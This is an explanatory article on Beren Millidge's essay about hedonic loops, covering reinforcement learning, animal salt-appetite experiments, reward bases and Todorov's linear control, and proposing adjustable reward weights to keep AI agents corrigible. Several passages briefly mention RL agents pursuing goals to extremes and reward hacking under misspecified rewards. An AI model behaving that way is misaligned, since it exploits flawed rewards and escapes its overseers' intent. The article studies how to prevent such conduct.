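# Beren Millidge's "Hedonic loops and taming RL"

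## What the essay argues

*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* is an essay by Beren Millidge about animal drives and artificial intelligence. He published it on his blog on 19 April 2023 and cross-posted it to the forum LessWrong. Millidge trained in machine learning and computational neuroscience. According to his CV, he was head of research at Conjecture, a London company, when the essay came out. He worked on AI alignment there, and in July 2023 he cofounded the AI company Zyphra.

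Millidge's essay is about reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns what to do from a numerical reward it receives after acting. An animal that has eaten enough immediately stops looking for food, even though it may have spent its whole life learning how to find it. Millidge asks what kind of learning allows such a quick change of aim, and whether engineers could build artificial agents that people can redirect as easily. He uses the term "hedonic loop" for the cycle in which a creature wants something, gets it and then wants it less.

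### Learning from reward

A woman who has moved to a new town goes out each day to find lunch. Her reward function assigns a reward to each situation, such as 4 for a sandwich from the bakery and 0 for walking. Her value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation. The street corner before the bakery gives no reward, but its value is 4 because a sandwich usually follows. Her policy is the learned rule that picks an action, in this case turning left at the corner.

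She could have arrived at that policy by model-free learning, adjusting her values or habits directly from experience without ever predicting where a street leads. Or she could use model-based planning: she has a learned map of the town, works out what each turn would bring and takes the best one. A common model-free rule, in the notation of the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is

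V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the present situation, r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the value of the next situation, γ is the discount on later rewards, and η is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between the reward she expected and the reward she received or now expects.

Now a doctor takes her off bread, so a sandwich is worth 0. Let η be 0.5 and γ be 1. On the first day, the corner keeps its value of 4 because the bakery it leads to still has a value of 4. The error appears only at the bakery, whose value drops to 2. On the second day, the corner drops to 3 and the bakery to 1, and on the third day the corner drops to 2. If a right turn leads to soup worth 1.5, she still turns left on the fourth morning. With a map, she would have needed to change only the sandwich's value, and she would have turned right on the first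 morning.

### Hunger in numbers

Hunger changes the reward for food in much the same way, several times a day, through a homeostatic loop. This is a feedback mechanism that keeps a quantity, such as blood sugar, within a healthy range. Suppose an animal's energy store has a set-point of 10 and a current level of 4, each meal adds 3, and the reward weight on food is the set-point minus the level. The weight starts at 6, then falls to 3 after one meal and to 0 after two, when food is no longer rewarding. If the animal eats a third meal, the weight falls to −3 and food becomes aversive. Once the body burns enough energy to bring the level below 10, the weight becomes positive again.

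Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version. They define drive as the distance between the body's state and its set-point, and reward as how much an outcome reduces drive. Their formula does not specify the exact measure of distance. The last column below uses the square of the distance.

| Meal | Level before | Weight on food before | Level after | Reward as fall in squared distance |
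|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 36 − 9 = 27 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| 4 | 13 | −3 | 16 | 9 − 36 = −27 |

The two measures differ at the third meal. The weight is the value of food at that moment, which is zero, while the drive formula gives the whole meal a negative score because the meal takes the animal past its set-point.

Real bodies need not contain a number like 10. A reader on LessWrong gave the example of leptin, a hormone released by fat cells. When an animal has little fat, it has little leptin, so certain neurons in the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain) become more active, and the animal feels hungry and eats. The reader saw feedback in this process but no set-point and no subtraction of one quantity from another. Millidge replied that the disagreement was mostly semantic, since one can describe the same process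 as if the neurons expected a certain level of leptin.

Millidge had explained why such loops might matter for AI in an earlier post, from November 2022. If evolution had given animals a fixed positive reward for eating, he wrote, any animal with a surplus of food would eat until it died. Evolution instead added negative feedback, so the reward for eating falls as the animal eats and eventually becomes negative. The result is satisficing, or aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible. He suggested adding the same kind of feedback to an artificial agent's reward. The better the agent did at one goal, the less it would gain from pushing further, so it would turn to its other goals before it did anything extreme. The thresholds and slopes would need tuning, and he conceded that evolution had not always tuned them well. He gave the example of obesity, which he attributed partly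 to food that is richer and tastier than the loop evolved to handle.

Millidge attributed the safety to negative feedback rather than to the reward changing. As a footnote to the 2022 post explains, any changing reward r(x), where x is the state of the world, can be rewritten as a fixed reward r(x, u), where u is the internal state, such as the level of the energy store. The negative feedback remains after this rewriting. In the example above, "food is worth 10 minus the level" is a fixed rule, and an agent that maximises it still stops eating at 10. Millidge's objection to the fixed form was practical. Because u depends on everything the agent has done before, the reward is defined over whole histories, which makes the computation intractable.

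In another footnote, Millidge addresses an old objection from decision theory that someone whose wants rise and fall can lose money to a trader who buys their lunch cheaply when they are full and sells it back for more when they are hungry. He considers this tolerable because hunger takes hours to return, which limits how often the trader can repeat the trade.

The 2023 essay begins with an engineering question that the 2022 post left open. A planner can switch to a new reward function at any time, but an agent that runs on learned values or a learned policy cannot, for the same reason that the woman kept turning left.

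### From animals to algorithms

We can observe that drives such as hunger constantly change what animals pursue, and nobody in the discussion disputes this. On the standard account of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, dopamine neurons broadcast prediction errors and a model-free policy learns from them. The policy compresses a lot of experience into a compact rule that fits the reward used during training. Millidge therefore inferred that if hunger changes the reward, the animal should have to relearn its behaviour. This inference depends on what the policy receives as input, and researchers can test it with mathematics and simulation, without animals.

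Several readers made this point. If hunger is one more input, like the sight of a fridge, an ordinary model-free learner can learn the rule "look for food when the stomach is empty" and never needs retraining. One reader argued that there is no real difference between a reward with adjustable parameters and an environment with a few more variables. This is the same argument as in the 2022 footnote, now used as an objection to the 2023 puzzle. Millidge agreed that animals could learn this way, but replied that it cannot be the full explanation, because experiments with salt deprivation showed that animals also adjust at once to a need they have never felt before.

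That answer matters more to the argument than the essay's layout suggests. Everyday hunger does not show that animals can do without retraining, because every adult animal has been hungry many times and could have learned what to do about it. Millidge needs an observation of an animal in a new bodily state, before it has tasted the relevant food in that state, and only a controlled experiment can provide one. The same experiment is also evidence against another possibility that Millidge raised and set aside, that the brain stores a separate policy for each state of need and switches between them.

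Planning would also explain a sudden change of behaviour, but Millidge gave two reasons for rejecting this explanation. One is that hedonic loops are too common. If animals had to plan their way around every change of appetite, the model-free part of the brain would be useless or even harmful, because it would keep driving behaviour that no longer met a need. Evolution is unlikely to have kept tissue that uses so much energy under those conditions. This inference is stronger against the view that planning controls all behaviour than against the view that planning picks the goal and habit handles skills that stay the same whether the animal is hungry or full, such as walking or cracking a nut.

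The other reason, which Millidge considered more conclusive, is that hedonic loops are far older than the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, where he thought planning happens. Insects have such loops but no cortex, and in his view they run entirely on model-free RL. Lacking a cortex doesn't establish that insects learn without any model of the world, which would take behavioural tests to determine. The dispute over what the salt experiments imply about planning depends on the same distinction.

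Millidge concluded from this that there must be a model-free algorithm whose goals an outside system can change while it runs, and which still behaves competently after the change. He added that the algorithm must be simple, because evolution found it so early, and that it must allow smooth blending, so that a slight rise in thirst shifts behaviour slightly towards water. He called the hedonic loop an existence proof, but it is weaker than that phrase implies. A mechanism's age is poor evidence that it is simple, since an old mechanism has had more time to gather refinements. And if planning, or hunger as an ordinary input, explains the animal evidence, there may be no special algorithm to find. The surest way to show that such an algorithm exists is to write one down, prove what it can do and run it. Millidge had two candidates, his own earlier model of "reward bases" and an older body of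 work known as linear RL.

Millidge described animals as almost entirely corrigible, meaning that they accept changes to their goals from outside without resisting them. But the hypothalamus is outside only the learned policy; it is still part of the animal and evolved with it. One LessWrong reader remarked that flexible goals are fine as long as somebody controls the agent. Millidge replied that people very rarely defy their basic drives, and that they follow moral ideals less reliably because the hypothalamus has no built-in drive for them. That is a reason to expect strong control where a drive exists, but it does not show that a person could take the hypothalamus's place in controlling an agent. Evidence for that would have to come from artificial agents.

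### Value programs

Millidge wanted an RL agent built with a layer of control around it that raises and lowers the weights on its goals. He called such a layer a "value program". In the brain, the hypothalamus does most of this adjusting with fairly simple loops, which he compared to PID controllers, the standard industrial devices that respond to the size of an error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. He thought engineers could write much more elaborate programs. He left open what the best value programs would be and called for experiments to find out.

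Millidge names three main uses for hedonic loops. An agent that answers a company's customer emails can illustrate each. First, a loop could limit the agent's effort by lowering the weight on answered emails as the backlog shrinks, so that the agent has no reason to go to extremes for the last few. Second, it could correct a misspecified reward. If the staff notice that the agent sends fast but useless replies, they can cut the weight on speed, and the replies improve that afternoon without a new training run. Third, it could make the agent hold back under uncertainty by lowering every weight when it is unclear what the agent should be rewarded for.

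Millidge presented all of this as a hope in 2023. Current model-free RL did not appear to have the properties he wanted. He suspected that large neural networks are close to linear inside, which would make their policies easy to combine, but he called the evidence at large scale speculative and warned against getting carried away. He said only that the goal "no longer seems completely insurmountable". Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, returned to the idea that simple controllers can steer systems far more complicated than themselves (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design). He was still careful, giving thermostats as a clear example but hunger and thirst only "more speculatively".

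The three hopes need different kinds of evidence. For capping effort, the evidence would be trained agents that stop once they have enough and still do the job. Early signs are mixed. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that, in small grid tasks, agents with a bounded homeostatic reward and an action that reset their needs mostly failed to learn the task.

Correcting a reward requires a mechanism that works, which is the essay's subject, and someone to notice that the reward is wrong. The body tracks hunger through hormones and blood sugar, but the email agent has no comparable measure of what the company really wants. In the 2025 post, Millidge listed this as a separate open question, asking what the sensors for alignment would be.

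Millidge has since become more pessimistic about having agents hold back when they are uncertain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, Millidge (2026) argued that misspecified rewards are built into current RL because nobody has enough information to write down a correct reward for a complex task. In theory, it would help a great deal if an agent kept track of its uncertainty about the reward, since it could then stop or ask for more information. But somebody has to specify that uncertainty, which requires the same missing information. He wrote that the pure form of this approach had been "quite a disappointment" in practical terms.

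## Animal experiments: how a new bodily need changes behaviour at once

Most laboratory rats have never run short of sodium, so researchers can create that need for the first time and watch what the rats do before they taste any salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, and Millidge bases his argument on their experiment.

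### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. When one lever appeared, a tube implanted in the rat's mouth delivered a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink anything that salty, so the researchers needed the tube. A lever on the opposite wall appeared before a squirt of sugar solution, and no squirt followed a third lever. The squirts arrived whatever the rat did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

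One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they showed the rats the levers again, without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, although they had not tasted salt since the injections, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not made them more interested in levers in general.

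Later that day the researchers turned the salt squirts back on. The rats now licked their lips and paws, as they do for pleasant tastes, but the salt lever became no more attractive, so the whole change in its appeal had come before the first taste. This is instant revaluation, a change in how an animal values a learned cue when a need changes, before it experiences the outcome again.

Once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the lever lost much of its appeal, but they didn't avoid it as much as they had before. Ordinary learning may explain the difference, because by then pleasant-tasting salt had followed the lever several times.

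Another laboratory found the same result using compartments instead of levers. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another. After both liquids were removed, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the researchers swapped the two groups' sodium states, the preferences also swapped.

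Millidge's footnote on the salt experiment contains two errors. He credits the experiment to "Morrison and Berridge", although the first author was Robinson. He also describes it as an intervention on valuation circuits in the hypothalamus, but the researchers injected drugs under the skin without touching the hypothalamus. His main inference still holds, since the rats did change their behaviour without new experience of salt. However, the experiment does not show that the hypothalamus made the change, which matters because the essay presents the hypothalamus as the controller.

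### Why ordinary learning predicts avoidance

Suppose that 9% salt is worth −10 to a rat with normal sodium, that the learning rate is 0.1, and that each appearance of the lever is a single step that ends with whatever follows the lever. After 50 pairings, the model-free rule from the previous section gives the lever a value very close to −10. Sodium shortage would make the salt worth +10, but the rule has stored only the −10, which doesn't depend on sodium. Under this rule, the rat should back away the next time it sees the lever.

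The learner should also keep backing away from the lever throughout the test. With no salt delivered, the reward is 0 and the first prediction error is +10, so the value rises from −10 to −9, then to −8.1, and reaches about −3.5 after ten appearances. It can approach zero but never exceed it. Even if salt arrived every time, the value would not turn positive until the seventh taste. In *Reward Bases* (2024), Millidge, Song and colleagues simulated a learner of this kind, and it kept avoiding the lever.

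The objection that hunger could be one more input to the policy is harder to dismiss. A reader of Millidge's essay compared the problem to three slot machines whose odds change from time to time. A gambler does badly after each change unless a light shows which odds now apply. Hunger is like that light, and an animal can use it because it has been hungry many times and learned how to respond. The sodium-depleted rat goes straight to the source of salt even though it has never lacked sodium before and so could not have learned what to do in that state.

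Millidge and colleagues make the same point about learners that treat the state of the body as part of the situation. They say such a learner may need several tastes of salt before its behaviour changes, because it has no experience of salt at low sodium levels. A network could in principle avoid this by extrapolating from small daily changes in sodium, but it would have to predict strong attraction from data in which very salty water was always disgusting. Treating bodily need as one more input is therefore a poor explanation of the salt result by itself. Training a separate policy for each need has the same problem, because these rats had never had a chance to train one for sodium shortage.

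### Planning or something simpler?

The rats must have learned what the salt lever predicted as well as how unpleasant it was. A response is Pavlovian when a cue triggers it regardless of what the response achieves, and the nibbling qualifies because it never produced any salt. Most computational work had assumed that Pavlovian values were model-free. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that the rats' values were model-based, because only a rat that expected saltiness in particular could revalue the salt lever and leave the other two alone.

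Dayan and Berridge also point out a problem with their own account. A rat trying to predict how the salt would taste would have only memories of disgust, so it would have to work out that the same taste would now be good. They knew of no complete algorithm that does this.

A reader on LessWrong also favoured planning, suggesting that the rat imagines the outcome and how it would feel. Millidge replied that the result is equally consistent with planning and with a model-free algorithm whose goals can change. He thought the second more likely because the response is so basic that brain regions below the cortex could handle it alone. He proposed an algorithm that uses reward bases, which are kinds of reward that the brain tracks separately. The rat would have learned to estimate how much salt follows the lever, and its current need would determine whether that salt counted for or against approaching.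 Millidge and colleagues reproduced the rats' switch in a simulation, but the simulation assumed that rats are born with a separate channel for salt.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a model. Dayan and Berridge treat any prediction of an outcome's identity as a basic kind of model. Millidge and colleagues call an algorithm model-based only if it learns how actions lead from one situation to the next and uses that knowledge to evaluate those actions. A stored estimate of future salt is therefore a model only by Dayan and Berridge's definition. The factual question is whether the rat has learned a chain of events that it can follow forwards, or only an estimate of the total salt it can expect.

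Some explanations fall between these two. Pavlov proposed, under the name stimulus substitution, that a cue comes to activate some of the brain regions that respond to the thing it predicts. Pigeons, for example, peck a key differently when it signals food than when it signals water. On this account, the lever would call up something like the taste of salt, and a brain short of sodium would respond to that taste as good. Dayan and Berridge regard this as perhaps the simplest kind of model, which needs no search through future possibilities. Another LessWrong reader proposed a similar system, in which hundreds of small learned predictors for events such as a salty taste feed into a reward calculation in the brainstem.

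*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had earlier given a formula for the switch. The animal keeps the value it learned for the cue, and a factor κ (kappa), set by the state of the body, adjusts that value when the cue appears. κ is 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning. For most changes of appetite, the formula multiplies the expected reward by κ. Multiplying by a positive number cannot turn disgust into attraction, so for salt the formula adds the logarithm of κ instead. With the learned value of −1.3 used in the paper's simulations, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7.

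The formula describes the size of the switch but not how a brain produces it. As Dayan and Berridge point out, the brain would need to know which κ belongs to which lever, and therefore that salt follows this lever. It would also have to separate the reward expected immediately from the rewards expected later, which it can't do if it stores only their total.

Rats without a neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, could still revalue what they had learned when they came to need salt, according to a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill. Dayan and Berridge cite this study and conclude that the neocortex is not necessary for the change. This gives some support to Millidge's view that lower brain regions are enough, but it does not rule out a simple model stored in those regions. The hippocampus, an older structure involved in memory, could also play a role, because surgeons can leave it in place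 when they remove the neocortex. Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, found that rats without a neocortex drank more salt solution when depleted of sodium. This is weaker evidence, because a rat with salt already in its mouth does not need to remember a cue.

### Cues and actions

Approaching a lever is much simpler than the whole learned policies Millidge wants to redirect. When rats must perform an action that used to produce salt, they often don't change their behaviour at once. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine concluded that an animal must taste a reward in its new bodily state before it will adjust how hard it works for that reward. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares their work with the lever experiment because the two seem to contradict each other.

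Dayan and Berridge discuss one way to reconcile them. A planning system might predict the salt's new value, but with low confidence because the bodily state is new. The habit system would not account for the new value or the uncertainty about it, so it would keep control until tasting the salt resolved that uncertainty. Predicting what follows a cue involves less uncertainty than predicting what an action will achieve, so planning could take control sooner when the rat only has to respond to a lever.

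Robinson and Berridge cite some positive evidence on actions from earlier work, in which sodium depletion directly increased rats' pressing of a lever paired with salt. But the lever was both the cue and the thing to press, so the rats may simply have been drawn to it. If animals do need a taste before they change their actions, they still adapt quickly, but only after new experience. That would be weaker than the immediate control over a trained policy that the essay infers from animals.

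### How to separate the explanations

The original experiment cannot distinguish a running total from a chain of events, because the salt came straight after the lever, but an experiment with a longer sequence could. Researchers would train two groups of rats with an early lever, then a late lever, then salt. Next they would repeatedly show both groups the late lever without the early one, followed by salt for one group and by nothing for the other. Finally, they would deplete both groups of sodium for the first time and show them the early lever.

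| What the rat has learned | Response to early lever if the late lever still brings salt | Response if the late lever now brings nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A running total of salt to come (reward bases) | Approaches | Approaches |
| A chain of events (planning) | Approaches | Does not approach |
| A salty taste linked only to the late lever (stimulus substitution) | Does not approach | Does not approach |

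A rat in the second group that relied on a running total would be misled by an out-of-date estimate for the early lever, which it had not seen since the change. The researchers would need to test the rats soon after the last training session, because the brain may use its model to update stored values during rest or sleep.

Existing results give a hint about the third row. Dayan and Berridge report that cues paired directly with an outcome change value immediately when the outcome does, while cues paired only with other cues change less. This favours a mechanism that works mainly on cues directly linked to the outcome. It is a mild problem for reward bases, because a running total should also pass back to earlier cues. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may instead explain why some cues fail to change value. It could blur the memory of a particular food into something vaguer, such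 as "tasty food", so that a change in the value of that food would no longer affect the cue.

Reward bases let an animal instantly revalue only the kinds of reward that its brain already tracks separately. But rats also respond less to a cue for a particular food after researchers make that food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. Rats seem unlikely to have a separate inborn channel for every flavour, so they probably also remember specific outcomes in some other way. Millidge and colleagues allow for this, as they claim that model-free learning can contribute to such behaviour but do not deny that mammals also plan.

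### Dopamine neurons

If the brain uses reward bases to track food and drink separately, some dopamine neurons should carry prediction errors mainly for food and others mainly for drink. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in recordings that Lak and colleagues had made of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that each predicted one of three amounts of juice or one of two amounts of banana.

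All 19 neurons responded to how much the monkey valued the reward, but 7 also responded differently depending on whether it was juice or banana. The test should pick out about one of the 19 by chance, and when the researchers shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times, they never found as many as 7. One neuron fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for its second-favourite reward, the larger piece of banana. Most of the neurons carried a mixture of signals rather than a signal for one kind of reward, so the researchers built a second version of their model that can learn from mixtures.

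This is suggestive evidence from a single animal, and it supports only half of the theory. The monkey wanted both rewards throughout, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether hunger or thirst changes the weight of each signal.

Millidge and colleagues describe an experiment that varied rats' needs. Researchers let the rats eat their fill of either food pellets or sugar, then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. On the first trial after the meal, the lever for the food they had just eaten produced a smaller dopamine response, before the rats had received any more of it. This fits a system that weights learned values by current need. But the rats had been full before, so they could have learned what to expect in that state, and a system that treats hunger as an ordinary input would also explain the result.

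Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats as they tasted a salt solution. When the rats had normal sodium levels, the salt pushed the neurons' activity below baseline. When they were short of sodium, the same solution produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. The recordings show that the reward itself depends on need, which all sides accept. They provide little evidence about instant revaluation, because the rats already had the salt in their mouths.

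A learner with no separate value for each kind of reward can produce much the same pattern. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents that calculate reward from how much closer they expect a taste to bring their sodium to its ideal level. The simulations reproduced the rise in dopamine responses to salt during deprivation and their fall as the animal recovers. The agents also treated lithium salt like sodium salt, as rats do, probably because the same taste fibres respond to both. That suggests an inborn link between the need for sodium and a particular taste. But these agents learn one value for each action and update it after drinking, so they do not explain why a rat would approach a lever it had always avoided.

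Verharen and colleagues also tested whether salt appetite needs dopamine. When they blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, sodium-depleted rats drank as much salt as before, although they drank less water. Silencing the whole region did reduce salt drinking, so the accumbens contributes to salt appetite in some way that does not depend on dopamine there. This counts against any account in which a need can change behaviour only through dopamine in the accumbens. However, the rats were freely drinking a solution they already knew, and the researchers did not test whether rats need dopamine to revalue a cue.

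Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in a separate group of 21 rats. Sodium need combined with the salt lever raised Fos by more than 450% in the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons, and by 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens. Need without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions. Dayan and Berridge infer that dopamine may carry model-based values as well as model-free ones. A reward-bases account would predict the same increase, and Fos can't distinguish the two explanations because it shows which neurons were active but not what they computed. The rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region often linked to planning, was not statistically significant.

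### Fruit flies

Millidge and colleagues draw their insect evidence from the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain. Cells there carry information about smells and other cues to output neurons, and dopamine neurons adjust those connections. The mushroom body is divided into compartments, and different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship or unpleasant events. This arrangement matches the simplest version of reward bases almost exactly, and much better than the mixed signals in the monkey do.

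The wiring shows that a fly could keep separate values for separate needs, but not whether it can use them in a state it has never been in, or whether it has a model of what follows a cue. A fly version of the salt experiment would test whether the fly can use these values in a new state, by combining a cue it has learned to avoid with a need it has never felt. Adding an early cue and a late cue would test whether it has a model of what follows a cue.

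## Mathematical results and simulations: recombining what an agent has learned

Millidge and colleagues give a short proof, only a few lines long, that a model-free learner can change its goal at once without retraining. The proof is for reward bases, the kinds of reward that an agent tracks separately. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm rats and flies turn out to use.

### Adding up values

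Let rᵢ be the amount of reward of kind i in a situation, and let mᵢ be the current weight on that kind, such as hunger for food. The total reward is

r = Σ mᵢrᵢ

The agent keeps a separate value function Vᵢ, or value basis, for each kind. It trains each one with the ordinary model-free rule, using only that kind of reward:

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + η[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

A value is the expected sum of discounted rewards along the path that the agent's policy takes. If the weighted reward goes into that sum, each weight can move to the front:

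V(s) = E[r(s) + γr(s′) + γ²r(s″) + …] = Σ mᵢE[rᵢ(s) + γrᵢ(s′) + γ²rᵢ(s″) + …] = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

When the weights change, the agent only has to add up its stored values again using the new ones. Say a left turn has a food value of 4 and a water value of 0, and a right turn has 1 and 3. A hungry agent with a weight of 1 on food and 0 on water scores left at 4 and right at 1, so it goes left. If it becomes thirsty and the weights change to 0.2 and 1, left scores 0.8 and right scores 3.2, and it goes right on the next step.

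Millidge also asked for smooth blending of goals. The scores change smoothly, but an agent that always takes the higher-scoring option will switch abruptly. With the food weight fixed at 1, it keeps going left until the water weight reaches 1. The simulated agents in the grid experiment instead chose at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores. Such an agent would go left 95% of the time at a water weight of 0 (no thirst), 65% at 0.8 and 50% at 1.

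That experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with three objects in random positions. Only one object was worth reaching at any time, and every 500 steps a different one became valuable. An ordinary model-free learner had to relearn its values after each change. The reward-bases agent adapted much faster but still needed some retraining, probably because its stored values were only approximate after limited exploration.

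An older method called the successor representation did about equally well. For each situation, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other situation, counting later visits less. To find a situation's value, the agent multiplies these expected visits by the reward in each situation and adds up the results. The woman whose doctor took her off bread would have stored one visit to the bakery after a left turn and one visit to the soup shop after a right turn. As soon as the sandwich was worth 0, left would score 0 and right 1.5, so she would turn right on the first morning.

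The successor representation needs more memory than value bases. On the 36-square grid, it stores 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while three value bases need only 36 × 3 = 108. On a 100 × 100 grid, it would store 100 million numbers and the value bases 30,000. But the successor representation can handle any new reward attached to the squares, including one that nobody anticipated.

### Where adding up values fails

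Reward bases only work for kinds of reward that someone specified in advance. In the simulated salt experiment, the researchers produced the switch by changing the weight on the hard-wired salt basis from −1 to 0.5, which they could not have done without that basis. The essay's proposed email agent would have the same problem. If engineers had tracked only speed and the number of emails answered, they could not later make it prioritize politeness, because it would have no stored values for it. Millidge and colleagues suggest that brains might also learn useful bases, but their model does not learn them.

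The proof also treats the weights as constant, but hunger falls as an animal eats. In the earlier energy-store example, the weight on food was 6, 3 and 0 before the first three meals. If a left turn leads to three meals in a row, the agent values it at 3 × 6 = 18 (ignoring discounting), but the meals will be worth 6 + 3 + 0 = 9. It would therefore pass up a right turn worth 12. Because the weights keep updating, the loop will still stop the agent from overeating, but the agent can choose the wrong path by then.

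A more general problem is that the stored values depend on the policy the agent was following when it learned them. Suppose a left turn leads to a second junction, where the agent used to choose at random between rewards of 10 and 0, and a right turn always gives 6. The agent has learned that left is worth 5 on average, so it goes right and gets 6. It would have picked the 10 at the second junction, but it never gets there. This may be another reason why the grid agent needed retraining, since it had spent the previous 500 steps heading for a different object.

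Choosing the action with the highest stored value therefore improves on the old policy but does not guarantee the best one. The essay calls the resulting policy optimal, and the 2024 paper also calls the recombined values "optimal". Both claims are too strong unless the old policy happens to suit the new goal. However, the paper's claims about animals are more cautious than the essay's, because they allow for planning alongside reward bases.

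### Todorov's linear problems

Ordinary optimal values do not add up because the agent picks the best action at every step, and the best action for a mixture of goals may not be the best for either goal alone. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) identifies this maximisation as the reason optimal solutions do not generally combine simply. The engineer and neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems in which the maximisation disappears.

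Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, starts with passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probabilities of moving from situation x to each next situation x′ if the agent does nothing. The agent can change these probabilities, but it pays a cost that grows with the size of the change. It also pays a cost q(x) for being in each situation. The cost-to-go v(x) is the total cost it can expect from x onwards if it acts as well as possible. Todorov then defines

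z(x) = exp(−v(x))

so that a situation with a low future cost has a high z. He shows that

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x)z(x′)

This equation is linear in z and has no maximisation in it. The best probability of moving to x′ is proportional to p(x′|x)z(x′).

This solves the problem with the two junctions. If the passive dynamics are a coin flip at each junction, the value of the second junction is log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰), or about 9.3, which is the reward of 10 minus a small penalty for departing from the coin flip. This is well above 6, so the agent goes left 96% of the time. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies the same mathematics to the brain. Its model stores a table of how close situations are under a default policy, much like the successor representation. The table stays the same when the goals change, but unlike the successor representation,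 it gives the values of acting well instead of the values of the default policy.

Solutions also combine. Take several tasks with the same passive dynamics, the same costs along the way and the same possible endings, which differ only in their final costs gᵢ. If a new task has a final cost g such that

exp(−g) = Σ wᵢexp(−gᵢ)

then its solution is z = Σ wᵢzᵢ. Millidge's essay describes this more loosely, as a linear combination of policies that is optimal for the same linear combination of rewards. In Todorov's result, the final costs add up only after the exponential. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, also from 2009, shows that the policies do mix, but with weights that change from one situation to the next.

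A small example shows the difference. An agent's passive moves take it to A or B with equal probability. One task gives final rewards of 0 at A and −4 at B, and the other gives −4 at A and 0 at B. The weights are 0.9 on the first task and 0.1 on the second. Mixing z gives

- A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.902
- B: 0.9 × e⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.116

so the agent goes to A with a probability of 0.902/1.018, or 0.89. If we average the rewards instead, A is worth −0.4 and B is worth −3.6, and the probability of A is 0.96.

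The gap matters more when a compromise is available. Suppose a third ending, C, has a reward of −1 in both tasks, and the tasks have equal weight. Averaging the rewards makes C the best ending, and the agent goes there 58% of the time. Mixing z makes C the worst ending, and the agent goes there 27% of the time. Todorov's rule is close to "do one task or the other", but an animal that is both hungry and thirsty would often do better with a place that has some food and some water. An agent can get the compromise by averaging the final rewards and then solving the linear equation again, which takes little computation if it has stored the table.

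Todorov's class leaves out many of the changes the essay is about. Combining solutions only works for changes to final costs, but hunger changes the worth of food an animal meets along the way, and a company might want to change the weight its email agent gives to speed at every step. The method also requires, as Todorov notes, that chance and the agent's control be able to produce the same moves, which excludes disturbances the agent cannot produce or counteract. Todorov gives a rule for learning z from experience alone, but the agent still needs p(x′|x), a very simple model of the next step, to turn z into action. The method is therefore not purely model-free.

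### Left or right, but not halfway

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that a driver at an intersection may want to turn left or right, but never wants a weighted average of the two. The reader thought picking one high-level policy at random and sticking to it would work better. Another reader replied that the basal ganglia may do something similar by letting one plan through and suppressing its close competitors.

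The objection is correct about averaging steering angles with fixed weights. Reward bases avoid the problem because they add the values of actions rather than the actions, and driving straight into the kerb has a low value for both goals. Todorov's rule avoids it when moves are discrete because it mixes probabilities. The agent in the example above goes to A 89% of the time and to B 11%, and never to a point in between.

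Todorov's version for continuous movement does average the control signals, but the weights depend on the situation. Each task's weight is wᵢzᵢ divided by the total over all the tasks. If a driver has equal w for turning left and right, and drifts left until z for the left turn is ten times z for the right turn, the driver gives the left turn 91% of the weight. Todorov simulated an arm that could reach for either of two targets. The arm went to one or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand. Halfway movements would appear if the targets were closer together or the penalty for missing them rose less steeply.

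### Combining skills in neural networks

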